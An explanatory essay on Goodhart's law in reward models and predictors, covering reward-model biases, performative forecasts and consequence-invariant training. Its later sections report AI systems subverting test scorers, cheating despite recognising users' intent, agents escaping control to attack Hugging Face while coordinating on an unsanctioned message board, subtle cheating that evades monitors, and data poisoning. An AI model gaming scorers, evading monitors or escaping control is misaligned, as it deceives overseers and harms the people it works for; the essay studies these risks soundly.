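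If the tails are light, something else has to explain why the gold score fell in the original experiments. Kwa and colleagues think that the errors depend on quality, perhaps because the features that inflate the proxy's score also make responses worse. They give an example in which dependence undoes the guarantee even though errors are unbiased and have light tails. Quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and only responses with a quality between −1 and 1 have errors, with a standard deviation of 2. Nearly all the highest scores then go to these mediocre responses. As selection gets harder, the average quality of the selected responses approaches a limit instead of continuing to rise. The paper gives this limit as 0, but comparing the densities as in the table suggests that it is 1.

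### Low average error and high regret

A reward model can be very accurate on its training distribution and still lead to a terrible policy. This can happen with any bad response that the starting policy almost never writes, say once in 10,000 responses. If the reward model ranks that response first but is right about everything else, its average error is tiny, yet the policy that maximizes its score always writes the bad response. The policy's regret is then the full difference between the best achievable quality and the quality of that response. Language models have too many improbable outputs for anyone to check them all.

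The reward model's average error stays bounded if optimization is limited. Let ε be the average size of its error on the starting policy's responses. If no response becomes more than C times as probable as it was, the average error on the new policy's responses is at most C × ε. For best-of-n, C is at most n, because a response can win only if it is one of the n draws. The bound is useful only for small n. In the example, the probability that the bad response is among the candidates is 0.1 percent with 10 candidates, 9.5 percent with 1,000 and 99.8 percent with 60,000.

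*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a less extreme example. A model gives one of three responses with probabilities of 49, 49 and 2 percent. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the reward model also responds to an irrelevant feature and scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. It ranks the two common responses correctly, so it looks reliable. Applying the exponential formula for the optimal policy, with a penalty of strength β, gives these results:

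| Penalty β | Probability of the rare response | Average score | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.04 | 6% | 0.617 | 0.861 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| No penalty | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

Moderate optimization helps because it mostly moves probability from the second response to the first. After that, the only way to raise the score is to write the rare response more often. The score rises by just 0.023 while acceptability falls by more than half.

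Not every harmful error leads to this kind of reversal. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes bad outputs with mediocre scores, above the policy's average but below the best output's score. Training can move the policy toward such an output and keep it there for a while. This slows progress, but the policy hasn't found a high score for bad work. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey of the method, describes the conditions under which optimizing an imperfect reward remains safe as an open problem.

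### Predictors that cannot represent the truth

Log-loss training can also leave a model badly wrong in some region, even with unlimited data and perfect optimization. This happens when the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the true distribution.

Suppose the data are an equal mixture of N(−3, 1) and N(3, 1), where N(m, v) is a normal distribution with mean m and variance v. The model can represent only a single normal distribution. Its expected log-loss is

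½ log(2πv) + [10 + m²] / (2v)

because the data have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 + 3² = 10. The loss is lowest at m = 0 and v = 10. The best available forecast is therefore N(0, 10), which has its peak at 0, exactly between the two clusters. Its density there is 0.126, while the true density is 0.0044, about 28 times smaller.

The loss accurately measures the quality of this forecast. Its expected loss is about 0.46 nats higher than that of the true distribution, and no other single normal distribution does better. A forecast of N(3, 1) would describe half of the data perfectly but have an expected loss of 10.4 instead of 2.6, because it gives almost no probability to the other half. Log-loss leads a limited model to spread its probability widely, including over regions with no data. Problems arise when someone relies on the forecast in those regions, for example by treating its most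 probable value as typical.

A limited policy makes the opposite error. Maximizing a reward with a KL penalty is equivalent to minimizing the KL divergence from the policy to the ideal policy, whereas log-loss minimizes the divergence from the truth to the forecast. If the ideal policy were the mixture, the divergence would be 0.69 for N(3, 1) and about 0.94 for N(0, 10), so a policy that covered only one cluster would do better than one spread across both.

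### Strictly proper rules can disagree

The choice among strictly proper rules matters for imperfect forecasts, as Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, shows with two forecasts of an outcome that follows N(0, 1). One is too wide and the other is too narrow by the same factor. With standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, the expected penalties are as follows, and lower is better in every column:

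| Forecast | Log-loss | Continuous ranked probability score | Spherical score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth, N(0, 1) | 1.42 | 0.564 | −0.531 |
| Too wide, N(0, 4) | 1.74 | 0.656 | −0.475 |
| Too narrow, N(0, 0.25) | 2.23 | 0.610 | −0.475 |

The wide forecast has the better log-loss, but the narrow one has the better continuous ranked probability score, which compares the forecast's cumulative probabilities with the outcome. Their spherical scores are equal. If a model could produce only these two imperfect forecasts, minimizing log-loss would select the one with the worse continuous ranked probability score.

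More generally, for yes-or-no events, log-loss tends to favor the more cautious of two equally wrong forecasts. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2012) compares forecasts that are too high or too low by the same amount. If the true probability of rain is 0.7, the expected log-loss is lower for a forecast of 0.6 than for one of 0.8 (0.633 against 0.639). The Brier score, which squares the error in the probability, is the same for both, and the spherical score is better for 0.8.

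The choice of scoring rule is a choice of proxy when the model is misspecified. Martin, Loaiza-Maya and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal probabilistic forecasts*, recommend training with a rule that rewards the kind of accuracy the forecaster needs, such as accuracy about extreme losses in a stock market. They found that this works only if the model is flexible enough to adapt to the rule. In one simulation, they fixed the model's average return at zero, so it couldn't shift toward extreme values, and training with a rule for extremes didn't reliably produce the best forecasts of extremes. When the model was flexible enough, matching the rule to the purpose helped more as misspecification increased.

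Unlike the reward-model version, this kind of Goodhart effect has a limit, because strictly proper scoring rules all have the same optimum and the disagreement between them disappears as a predictor approaches the truth.

### Unfamiliar queries

The single normal distribution fitted to two clusters assigns values above 9 a probability of about 0.2 percent, while the true probability is about one in two billion. Like the earlier error about a rare disaster, this error barely affects the average loss.

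Whether such an error counts as Goodhart's law depends on how the query came up. In the braking example, suppose the distance in feet is 0.05 times the square of the speed in miles per hour. A straight line through the true distances at 20 and 30 miles per hour is off by at most 1.25 feet between those speeds. At 70 miles per hour, it predicts 145 feet, but the true distance is 245 feet.

A driver who uses the line to predict her braking distance at 70 miles an hour, because that is the speed limit on her road, gets a dangerously wrong answer. This seems to be an ordinary failure of extrapolation, because nobody chose 70 based on the line's prediction there, and fitting the line put no pressure on anyone to drive faster. Now suppose an official uses the same line to find the highest speed limit with a predicted braking distance of at most 150 feet. She chooses 72 miles an hour, where a car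 needs 259 feet. This is extremal Goodhart, because she optimized against the line's predictions, which led her to a speed where they were far too low.

Developers choose a model by its loss on familiar data, but they want accurate answers in use. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe testing on a fixed dataset as a proxy for performance after deployment. By this reasoning, the driver's case is also Goodhart's law if further training improves the loss on familiar data while making answers to unfamiliar questions worse. Something like this happened to the overtrained OLMo models, which had a lower loss but responded less well to fine-tuning. If further training leaves the unfamiliar answers as bad as they were, optimization didn't cause the proxy to fail.

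Users who select extreme queries fall between the driver and the official. Someone who asks about record floods will get larger errors than usual, but hasn't selected for errors in a particular direction. Someone who asks about 1,000 plans and keeps the one with the highest predicted chance of success is selecting for overestimates. If the predictor badly overrates one plan in 10,000, there is a 9.5 percent chance that the 1,000 include such a plan, the same as for the bad response in best-of-n.

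New data help with both problems, but more with the driver's. A few measurements at 70 miles an hour correct the answer about that speed. Developers can also correct the prediction at the speed the official chose, but a new search may lead to another speed where the model's prediction is still wrong.

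## Causal Goodhart: predictions and policies that change what they measure

In causal Goodhart, the optimizer's own action breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. This did not happen to the official who set a speed limit with a faulty line. She chose a speed at which her line was wrong, but her choice did not change how braking distance depends on speed. The best-studied example of causal Goodhart in reward models is answer length. Causal Goodhart affects predictors when somebody acts on their outputs or publishes them.

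### Answer length as a proxy for quality

Suppose thorough writers produce answers that are both longer and better. Let T be a writer's thoroughness and W an unrelated tendency to wordiness, both with a standard normal distribution. An answer's length, measured from the average, is T + W, and its quality is T. If a reward model could see only the length, its best estimate would be

E[quality | length] = length / 2

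This estimate is correct for answers that people wrote. An answer of length 4 picked from a large collection of them has an average quality of 2. But if a policy pads an average answer to length 4, the result has a quality of 0, because padding adds length without thoroughness. The reward model gives both answers the same score.

This is causal Goodhart by Garrabrant's test, since the problem goes away if one finds an answer that is already long instead of lengthening one. It also fits Manheim and Garrabrant's model of the cobra effect, in which an agent raises the metric by finding and changing an additional cause of it that used to be constant or unobserved.

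The causal label doesn't fit perfectly. A real reward model takes the whole answer as input and could learn to recognize padding. If its training data contain few padded answers, the failure is also extremal, because the policy has moved to unfamiliar text. Reinforcement learning also counts as selection, not intervention. The causal description applies to features of responses. Before training, long answers were mostly long because of their content, and afterward they may be long because length raises the reward. This description is useful because it suggests a test, changing only an answer's length and seeing whether the score changes.

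### Measuring one feature at a time

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, ran this test for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite an answer to add one feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites keeps the effects of rewriting itself from distorting the result. For each feature, they made 100 pairs and collected three human judgments per pair.

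Averaged over the features, people slightly disliked having more of a feature (a correlation of −0.12 with their preferences), while a reward model favored it (+0.36). Lists were partly an exception, because people usually liked them too. Across all the pairs, the models disagreed with the human majority 39.4 percent of the time.

The preference may have come from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 human comparisons used to train the reward models, labelers chose the formatted response 65.5 percent of the time when only one of the two was formatted. For jargon the figure was 54.4 percent. A reward model can lower its training log-loss by using such regularities, since they help predict the labelers' choices.

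Bharadwaj and colleagues then fine-tuned the reward models on additional comparisons. They took a response that labelers had rejected, added one of the features, and marked the original winner as better than the altered response. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, and the average gap between how often models and people preferred the altered response fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The improvement was large for vagueness (22.8 points) and jargon (17.1) but small for length (3.4), and disagreement rose for lists and flattery. One likely reason is that the added feature always appears on the losing side of the new comparisons. This trains a model to give responses with the feature lower scores, when the aim was for the feature to have no effect on the score.

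Such overcorrection seems to have affected length in newer reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five models on school mathematics problems, where an answer can grow longer and stay correct. Each problem came with a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 170 words on average) and a padded correct answer (about 480 words). A model that ignores length should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded. An older reward model performed at chance when the answers had similar lengths but usually chose the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, did worse when the correct answer was padded and sometimes preferred the shorter wrong answer.

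Fein and colleagues corrected this inside the network. They averaged the reward model's internal activations over padded answers and over concise ones, and took the difference as a direction p for length. They then replaced each activation vector h with

h − (p · h) p

which removes the part of h that lies along p. This significantly reduced the length effect without lowering accuracy on concise answers. The same method reduced a preference for confident wording, which had led all five models to favor a plainly stated wrong answer over the same answer with a hedge. It worked poorly for flattery and for a preference for the writing style of particular language models, which a single direction doesn't seem to capture.

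*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) lists other debiasing methods: datasets balanced by length, explicit length penalties, and ODIN, which splits the reward into a quality part and a length part and discards the length part. It notes that most methods address one bias and require researchers to identify it first. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes a reward model that separates causal from non-causal features during training, and reports that the model's scores depend less on length and flattery than those of strong alternatives.

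### What a length penalty can do to the policy

Most of these tests score a fixed set of responses. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) instead trained a policy against a corrected reward. The policy was a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, trained with reinforcement learning against an 8-billion-parameter reward model. They subtracted up to 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens and did four training runs for each setting.

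| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but they became more confident and less accurate. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues say confidence rose because hedging takes words and reward models already score confident answers higher, so a length penalty further rewards answers that don't hedge. Accuracy may have fallen for another reason, such as shorter answers leaving less room to work out a response, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. It also used only one small policy and one reward model, so the effect may be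 larger or smaller elsewhere.

They also prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can reliably detect this problem. In their construction, four starting policies train against the same reward model with the same correction. One improves cleanly, one improves but also acquires a new bias, one replaces the old bias with a new one and gets no better, and one gets worse because the correction went too far. The test set and the reward model are the same in all four cases, so every score computed from them is also the same, even one that uses the true quality of each test response.

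An earlier correction method fits a curve to the relation between length and reward across all prompts and subtracts it. On a set of general instructions, this reduced the average absolute correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n sampling compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the four newer reward models all tended to score shorter answers higher after the correction. For three of them, this correlation was larger in absolute size than before.

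Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting reward models and found none that reported enough to show that a correction had removed a bias rather than shifted it to another feature. They recommend optimizing against the corrected reward from at least two different starting policies, then measuring changes in length, confidence and flattery as well as quality. This would detect the shift in their own experiment, but a policy could still exploit a feature that nobody measured.

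### A predictor's own output as evidence

In the example with thorough writers, length was evidence about a hidden cause until the policy started to set the length. A predictor can likewise make the mistake of treating its own outputs as evidence about a hidden cause.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert who has been told which box holds the prize always opens that one. A predictor trains on records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not of what the expert had been told.

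The predictor learns to give each box a probability of one half before the expert moves. Once the expert has opened box 1, the predictor gives the prize a probability of 1. Both forecasts are exactly right, and its log-loss on the records is as low as possible.

Now let the predictor play in the expert's place. It draws a box from its own forecast and gets box 1. If it processes this choice as it would process the expert's, the calculation is

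P(prize | box 1) = Σ P(prize | arrangement, box 1) × P(arrangement | box 1) = 1

It would assign probability 1 to winning the prize whichever box it drew, although the true probability is one half. The error is in the last factor. The expert's choice is evidence about the arrangement because the arrangement caused it, whereas a random draw is independent of the arrangement.

The repair is to treat the predictor's own choice as an intervention, written do(box 1). An intervention can change beliefs about its effects but not about its causes, so the arrangement keeps its original probability:

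P(prize | do(box 1)) = Σ P(prize | arrangement, box 1) × P(arrangement) = 1/2

The mistake can also compound. Suppose the expert picks the right box only 90 percent of the time, and the predictor makes several choices before anyone opens a box. After choosing box 1 once, the predictor assigns a 90 percent chance to the prize being there, so it chooses box 1 again 82 percent of the time. After it chooses box 1 twice, it raises the chance that the prize is there to 98.8 percent, although it still hasn't observed anything.

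Something similar may happen when a language model doesn't know someone's birthday and samples a date at random, say March 7. In ordinary text, a writer who gives a date usually knows it, so the best prediction of the following text treats March 7 as correct. The model may then base further claims on that random date.

Conditioning is harmless if the predictor's input includes everything that influenced the expert's choice. If the input includes the arrangement, the choice adds no information, and both formulas give the same answer. Otherwise the correct prediction depends on the causal structure, which the records alone don't determine. The records would look the same if opening a box caused the prize to appear inside, and in that case certainty would be justified.

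Ortega and colleagues point out that asking a predictor for actions that go with success causes the same problem. Suppose drivers know whether the road is icy, and they drive fast and arrive early when it is clear but drive slowly and arrive late when it is icy. Given a record that ends in an early arrival, a perfect predictor infers that the driver drove fast. Someone who uses this as advice for arriving early will drive fast on ice half the time if half of all roads are icy.

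More training on the same records wouldn't help in these cases, because the predictor already fits those records. The propriety theorem covers only contexts that occur under the data distribution, and a choice made by the predictor itself isn't such a context. If somebody picks actions by their predicted success, this is causal Goodhart. High predicted success used to go with good outcomes because informed people chose the actions.

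### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can also influence the event it predicts, in which case it is called performative. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules assumes this doesn't happen, and quotes a 1956 paper by McCarthy that states the assumption explicitly.

Suppose that publishing a probability p for some event changes the event's actual probability to

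f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p

A forecast p is self-consistent if it is still correct after publication. Here that means p = 0.2 + 0.6p, whose only solution is 0.5. The table compares this forecast with three others by expected log score, which is negative log-loss, so higher is better. Entropy is calculated for the event after publication, and the figures are rounded.

| Published probability | Actual probability | Entropy | Error (KL) | Expected log score |
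|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0 | −0.693 |
| 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.664 | 0.015 | −0.679 |
| 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.613 | 0.053 | −0.665 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.573 | 0.104 | −0.677 |

The best report is about 0.83, which makes the event about 70 percent likely. It overstates the probability by 13 percentage points but still scores better than the accurate report. The propriety theorem treats the entropy as a constant, but here the forecaster can lower it by making the event more predictable, and the gain of 0.081 outweighs the 0.053 lost to inaccuracy. A report of about 0.17 scores equally well, because it makes the event about 70 percent likely not to happen. The accurate report is a local minimum of the score, so a small move in either direction improves it.

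The size of the error follows from setting the slope of the expected score to zero. If α is the slope of f at the best report, then

p − f(p) = α × p(1 − p) × log[p / (1 − p)]

With α at 0.6 and p at 0.83, the right side is about 0.13, which matches the table. The product of the terms other than α is never larger than about 0.224. So if α is 0.1, meaning the event's probability moves by a tenth of any change in the report, the best report is off by at most about 2.2 percentage points.

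Perdomo and colleagues introduced a general theory of performative prediction in 2020. A model is performatively optimal, like the report of 0.83, if it has the lowest loss when each model is scored on the data that its own deployment produces. A model is performatively stable, like the report of 0.5, if no other model has a lower loss on the data that results from deploying it. Perdomo and colleagues showed that optimal and stable models can differ, and they bounded the distance between them.

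In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove that no strictly proper scoring rule solves the problem in every case. Under any such rule, the best-scoring report can fail to be self-consistent, even when only one self-consistent forecast exists and any change in the report causes a smaller change in the outcome's probability. If f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring report is almost never self-consistent. In simulations with a quadratic rule, errors above 5 to 10 percent were common.

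Scoring rules offer a partial remedy for yes-or-no events. If the forecast has limited influence, Oesterheld and colleagues can design a rule whose best-scoring report is arbitrarily close to self-consistent. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also constructs rules for yes-or-no events that remove the incentive to manipulate. But Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee a nearly self-consistent report when there are more than two outcomes, and a language model chooses among many thousands of tokens.

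Several self-consistent forecasts can exist at once. In another of their examples, a newspaper publishes the probability p of a bank run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The actual probability becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

so forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent all come true. The expected log-loss is 0.325 at both 10 and 90 percent, so the loss is indifferent between a probable run and a probable escape. A forecaster free to exaggerate would do better still. Its best report on the low side is about 5.5 percent, with a loss of 0.301. On the high side it is about 97.5 percent, which makes a run 94 percent likely and has a loss of 0.252. The forecaster with the best score would help to cause the run.

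### Consequence-invariant training

Ordinary log-loss training doesn't reward a model for influencing what it predicts, because the text is already written. The danger comes from training or selecting a model on outcomes that its own predictions affected.

Bengio and colleagues (2026) turn this observation into a requirement. They call training consequence-invariant if nothing in the objective, the parameter updates or the choice of checkpoint rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. The dataset stays fixed during a training run. Developers who later observe the effects of a published prediction may add them to the data for a subsequent run as ordinary records.

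The predictor can still learn about the effects of predictions. Bengio and colleagues require it to answer questions of the form "how likely is the event if we publish q?", treating publication as an intervention, as in the example with the boxes. In the first example above, a correct predictor answers 0.2 + 0.6q for each q. Each question has one correct answer because it specifies what is published, so strict propriety applies to it again.

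Separate software, called a scaffold, decides what to publish. It searches for a value q that equals the predictor's answer to the question about publishing q, and finds 0.5. The report of 0.83 fails this check because the predictor answers 0.70 when asked about publishing 0.83.

Accuracy alone wouldn't stop a predictor from steering what it predicts. In another example from the paper, a number z moves one step up or down at a time, and publishing any probability between 1/4 and 3/4 for an upward step makes that the true probability. A predictor could therefore steer z toward 10 with accurate forecasts by giving 3/4 whenever z is below 10 and 1/4 whenever it is above.

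To rule this out, Bengio and colleagues formalize the requirement as a symmetry. A consequence-invariant predictor must give the same answers after any exchange of possible futures that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged. In the example, up and down are interchangeable, so if the predictor gives an upward step probability 3/4 at z = −5, it must give it probability 1/4 at z = 5. Steering toward 10 would require 3/4 at both points. The exact Bayesian posterior always has this symmetry.

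Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this protection has limits. The invariance requirement doesn't exclude steering z toward 0, because doing so respects the symmetry. More generally, invariance protects only against preferences between futures that the prior treats as interchangeable. A half-trained network will usually violate invariance because its errors are lopsided, so they impose the requirement on the training process instead of on every intermediate predictor. They also say that invariance is hard to verify by observing a system's behavior. The requirement removes a direct reason for training to favor predictors that steer events, but it doesn't guarantee that training never produces one.

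### Retraining on a world the predictor has influenced

Even if training is consequence-invariant within each run, a feedback loop can still form across runs. A predictor's forecasts affect events, data about those events enters the next dataset, and the next predictor learns from it.

In the simplest version of this loop, each new predictor reports the frequency of the event that followed its predecessor's forecasts. With f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p and a first report of 0.83, the later reports are 0.70, 0.62, 0.57 and 0.54, approaching 0.5. Each round multiplies the distance from 0.5 by 0.6. The expected loss rises from 0.665 to 0.693, even though each predictor fits its own data perfectly. A process that exploited its influence would have stayed at 0.83. Oesterheld and colleagues report similar results for repeated retraining, repeated gradient descent and prediction markets, all of which lead to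 self-consistent or nearly self-consistent forecasts.

This supports the claim that training on fixed data doesn't by itself produce manipulation, but such training doesn't ensure a good outcome. In the bank example, repeated retraining moves a first forecast of 55 percent to 10 percent, and a first forecast of 65 percent to 90 percent. The loop can produce a bank run even if nobody wants one and every training run satisfies the requirement.

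A predictor that models its own influence could warn about this, but the data may not show how large the influence is. Suppose an event happens 80 percent of the time after a published forecast of 80 percent. The forecasts may have helped cause the events, or the predictor may simply have had good information. As with the boxes, the information behind a forecast is a common cause of the forecast and its apparent success. Developers could separate the two explanations by withholding some forecasts at random or publishing slightly altered ones. Bengio and colleagues suggest a milder version, in which developers create small artificial situations where predictions affect outcomes and add the results to the training data.

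Selection by the developers is harder to control. Suppose a company releases two versions of a predictor, one reporting 0.5 and the other 0.83, and keeps the one with the lower loss on later events. It will keep the version that exaggerates. Bengio and colleagues forbid choosing checkpoints by their error after deployment, and their definition also excludes using deployment outcomes to decide which predictors to build next. In practice this restricts the whole organization, including decisions about architecture, data and funding that engineers don't usually consider part of training. Customers could have the same effect by switching to whichever forecaster has the best record. Consequence-invariance therefore seems easy enough to achieve in a single run but difficult to maintain over many generations of a commercial product.

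### Choosing among self-consistent forecasts

When several forecasts are self-consistent, the predictor's answers don't determine which one to publish. In the bank example, the predictor correctly assigns a run a 10 percent probability if the newspaper publishes 10 percent, and a 90 percent probability if it publishes 90. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to the scaffold, which must follow explicit criteria that people can audit. It may, for example, prefer the forecast with the lower predicted probability of a specified harm.

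This is better than leaving the choice to the training process, where nobody could inspect it. But the system as a whole now picks forecasts partly for their consequences, which the predictor was designed not to do. Some of the other criteria the paper permits can't decide between the two forecasts, because both are self-consistent and have the same expected log-loss. A scaffold that starts with some value and repeatedly replaces it with the predictor's answer would end at 10 or 90 percent depending on which side of 60 it started, so a small error in the starting value could determine whether the bank fails.

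Sometimes no self-consistent forecast exists. Suppose drivers take a bridge only if the published chance of a traffic jam is below 50 percent. A jam is then 90 percent likely after a low forecast and 10 percent likely after a high one, so every forecast is wrong by at least 40 percentage points. The paper proposes publishing the forecast closest to being self-consistent, but here that forecast is still badly wrong.

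The scaffold can also decline to publish. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the cautious option and say that cases where silence is risky need separate analysis. The bank may be such a case, because readers used to a daily forecast could take its absence as bad news.

An audited criterion works best where people agree about what counts as harm. Almost everyone, for example, would prefer the forecast that prevents a bank run. But if forecasts of 40 and 60 percent for a candidate's victory were both self-consistent, neither could be preferred for its accuracy, and whoever wrote the criterion would influence the election.

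## Adversarial Goodhart: who gains by exploiting the objective

Adversarial Goodhart occurs when another agent stands to gain by exploiting the metric that developers optimize. For example, whoever writes the rule for choosing among self-consistent election forecasts could write it to favor a candidate. When developers optimize a reward, the obvious adversary is the policy, because training favors high scores however the policy gets them. A predictor doesn't lower its loss by fooling anyone, so the possible adversaries are the people who supply its data and, more speculatively, a goal-directed process inside the predictor.

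### When a policy counts as an adversary

Manheim and Garrabrant define adversarial Goodhart so broadly that nearly every policy trained on a reward is an adversary. Their definition includes a "non-causal cobra effect", in which an agent with an incentive to raise the metric merely selects more strongly for it. The fall in gold scores would count as adversarial under this definition. Gao and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for a policy that actively manipulates the proxy. They wrote in 2022 that their models were not powerful enough to do this, and warned that their scaling laws might break down, perhaps abruptly, once models became powerful enough.

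The narrower definition excludes some real failures of learned reward models. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026) describes an OpenAI reward model that gave higher scores to outputs mentioning goblins and similar creatures. Models trained against it learned to mention creatures, as did new models whose fine-tuning data included their outputs. This required no information about the reward model, since training made high-scoring outputs more frequent. A policy that manipulates its judge would do more, such as looking for weaknesses in a scorer it had never encountered in training.

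The formula for the optimal policy suggests why the change could be abrupt. Suppose all responses score the same except one, which fools the judge and scores 10 points higher. The table gives the probability that the optimal policy produces that response when training starts from a weak model, which produces it once in a trillion responses, and from a stronger model, which produces it once in a million.

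| Penalty β | Weak model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 in 100 million | 2% |
| 0.7 | 2 in a million | 62% |
| 0.5 | 5 in 10,000 | 99.8% |

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that the policy sometimes produces. The response that fools the judge stays rare in the weak model at all of these penalties, but in the stronger model a modest change in the penalty changes it from a rare response to the usual one.

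### Models that cheat fixed tests

By 2025, some models could manipulate a scorer. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, tested o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, on programming and AI research tasks (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, 2025). The model sometimes got a high score by subverting the code that scored its work. It tried this in 0.7 percent of runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks, and in every run on one task from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. METR saw similar behavior in o1, an earlier OpenAI model, and in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

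The model often had the information to recognize that users didn't want this. After o3 produced a plan to cheat on one task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan fit the user's intention, and it answered no every time. Instructions not to cheat made almost no difference. On another task, according to figures that MIRI reproduces, o3 cheated in 16 of 20 runs with the original prompt and 19 of 20 when the prompt asked for methods the designer had probably intended, though the increase may be chance. When METR presented the task as help for scientists doing important research, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 runs, but it may have recognized the story as artificial.

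METR didn't train the model on its tests, so the model received no reward for passing them. METR treats the cheating as evidence about earlier training, in which similar behavior had presumably earned reward. On one programming task, the agent often tried to read stored answers that didn't exist, which looks more like a habit from training than a response to the task.

### The Hugging Face incident

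A more serious case followed in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The first explanation, from OpenAI, was that the agents broke in to steal solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

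Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, then spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behavior and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) revised the explanation. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the benchmark's scorer worked, and stealing the answers was secondary. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the findings in the same report, says that the agents had a general way to cheat on the benchmark within four hours, then worked for days on getting the scorer to accept it. About 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox, shared a message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned.

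The revised motive, studying the scorer, fits adversarial Goodhart better than stealing an answer key, which exploits poor security. An agent that studies the scorer is looking for a gap between the proxy and the goal, where the scorer accepts work that the designers would reject.

### From fixed tests to learned reward models

The o3 and Hugging Face cases concern the scorer of a test, not a reward model fitted to human preferences. The goblin case involved a learned reward model, but nothing in it suggests deliberate manipulation. The evidence that policies actively manipulate learned reward models is therefore weaker than the evidence that they cheat on tests.

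METR expects similar behavior in any kind of reinforcement learning, because training against a judge rewards answers that convince the judge, whether or not they do what the user wanted. One of its results suggests that the effect could be smaller with learned judges. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench as on HCAST, and the first explanation METR suggests is that o3 could read the entire scoring function on RE-Bench. A policy usually can't read a reward model's parameters, but it receives many scores during training, and a language model has already learned a lot about what people find persuasive.

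Developers could penalize cheating that a monitor detects. Suppose a successful answer or an undetected cheat earns 1 point, and a detected cheat loses 1 point. Honest work succeeds half the time and otherwise earns nothing, so its expected reward is 0.5. If the monitor catches 90 percent of crude cheats and 10 percent of subtle ones, a crude cheat earns −0.8 on average and a subtle one earns 0.8. The penalty eliminates crude cheating, but subtle cheating still earns more than honest work. METR cites evidence from OpenAI that training against a monitor can have this effect, and suggests using the monitor to find flaws in the scoring and then fixing them, instead of punishing the model.

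METR's larger worry is that this kind of training may favor models that don't share the developers' aims, because a model that declines to cheat in a flawed environment scores lower than one that cheats. A model might also cheat to keep training from changing its goals.

### Whoever supplies the data

People may plant text to teach a predictor something false, even though log-loss training on existing text has no judge to convince. They fit Manheim and Garrabrant's model of an agent who knows which metric the regulator will use. In the simplest version of that model, the quantity the agent selects for is uncorrelated with the agent's goal over all possible states and correlates with it only among the states the regulator selects. Similarly, planted documents do little for the people who plant them until somebody trains on them.

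Suppose a dataset of a billion documents includes ten honest reviews of an obscure product, all of which call it unsafe. The manufacturer adds 90 reviews that call it safe. A predictor that minimizes log loss by matching the data perfectly gives "safe" a probability of 90 percent when it continues a review of this product.

The planted reviews make up less than one ten-millionth of the dataset. Adding nine billion documents on other subjects wouldn't weaken their effect, because only honest reviews of the same product counteract them. Validation wouldn't reveal them either, because a random sample of 10,000 documents has less than a 0.1 percent chance of including one.

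Experiments also suggest that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues reported in 2025 that a small, nearly constant number of them was enough to implant an unwanted behavior in language models of very different sizes, although the larger models had trained on much more clean text. A network can evidently learn a distinctive pattern that a few documents repeat consistently, even though rare questions contribute little to the average loss.

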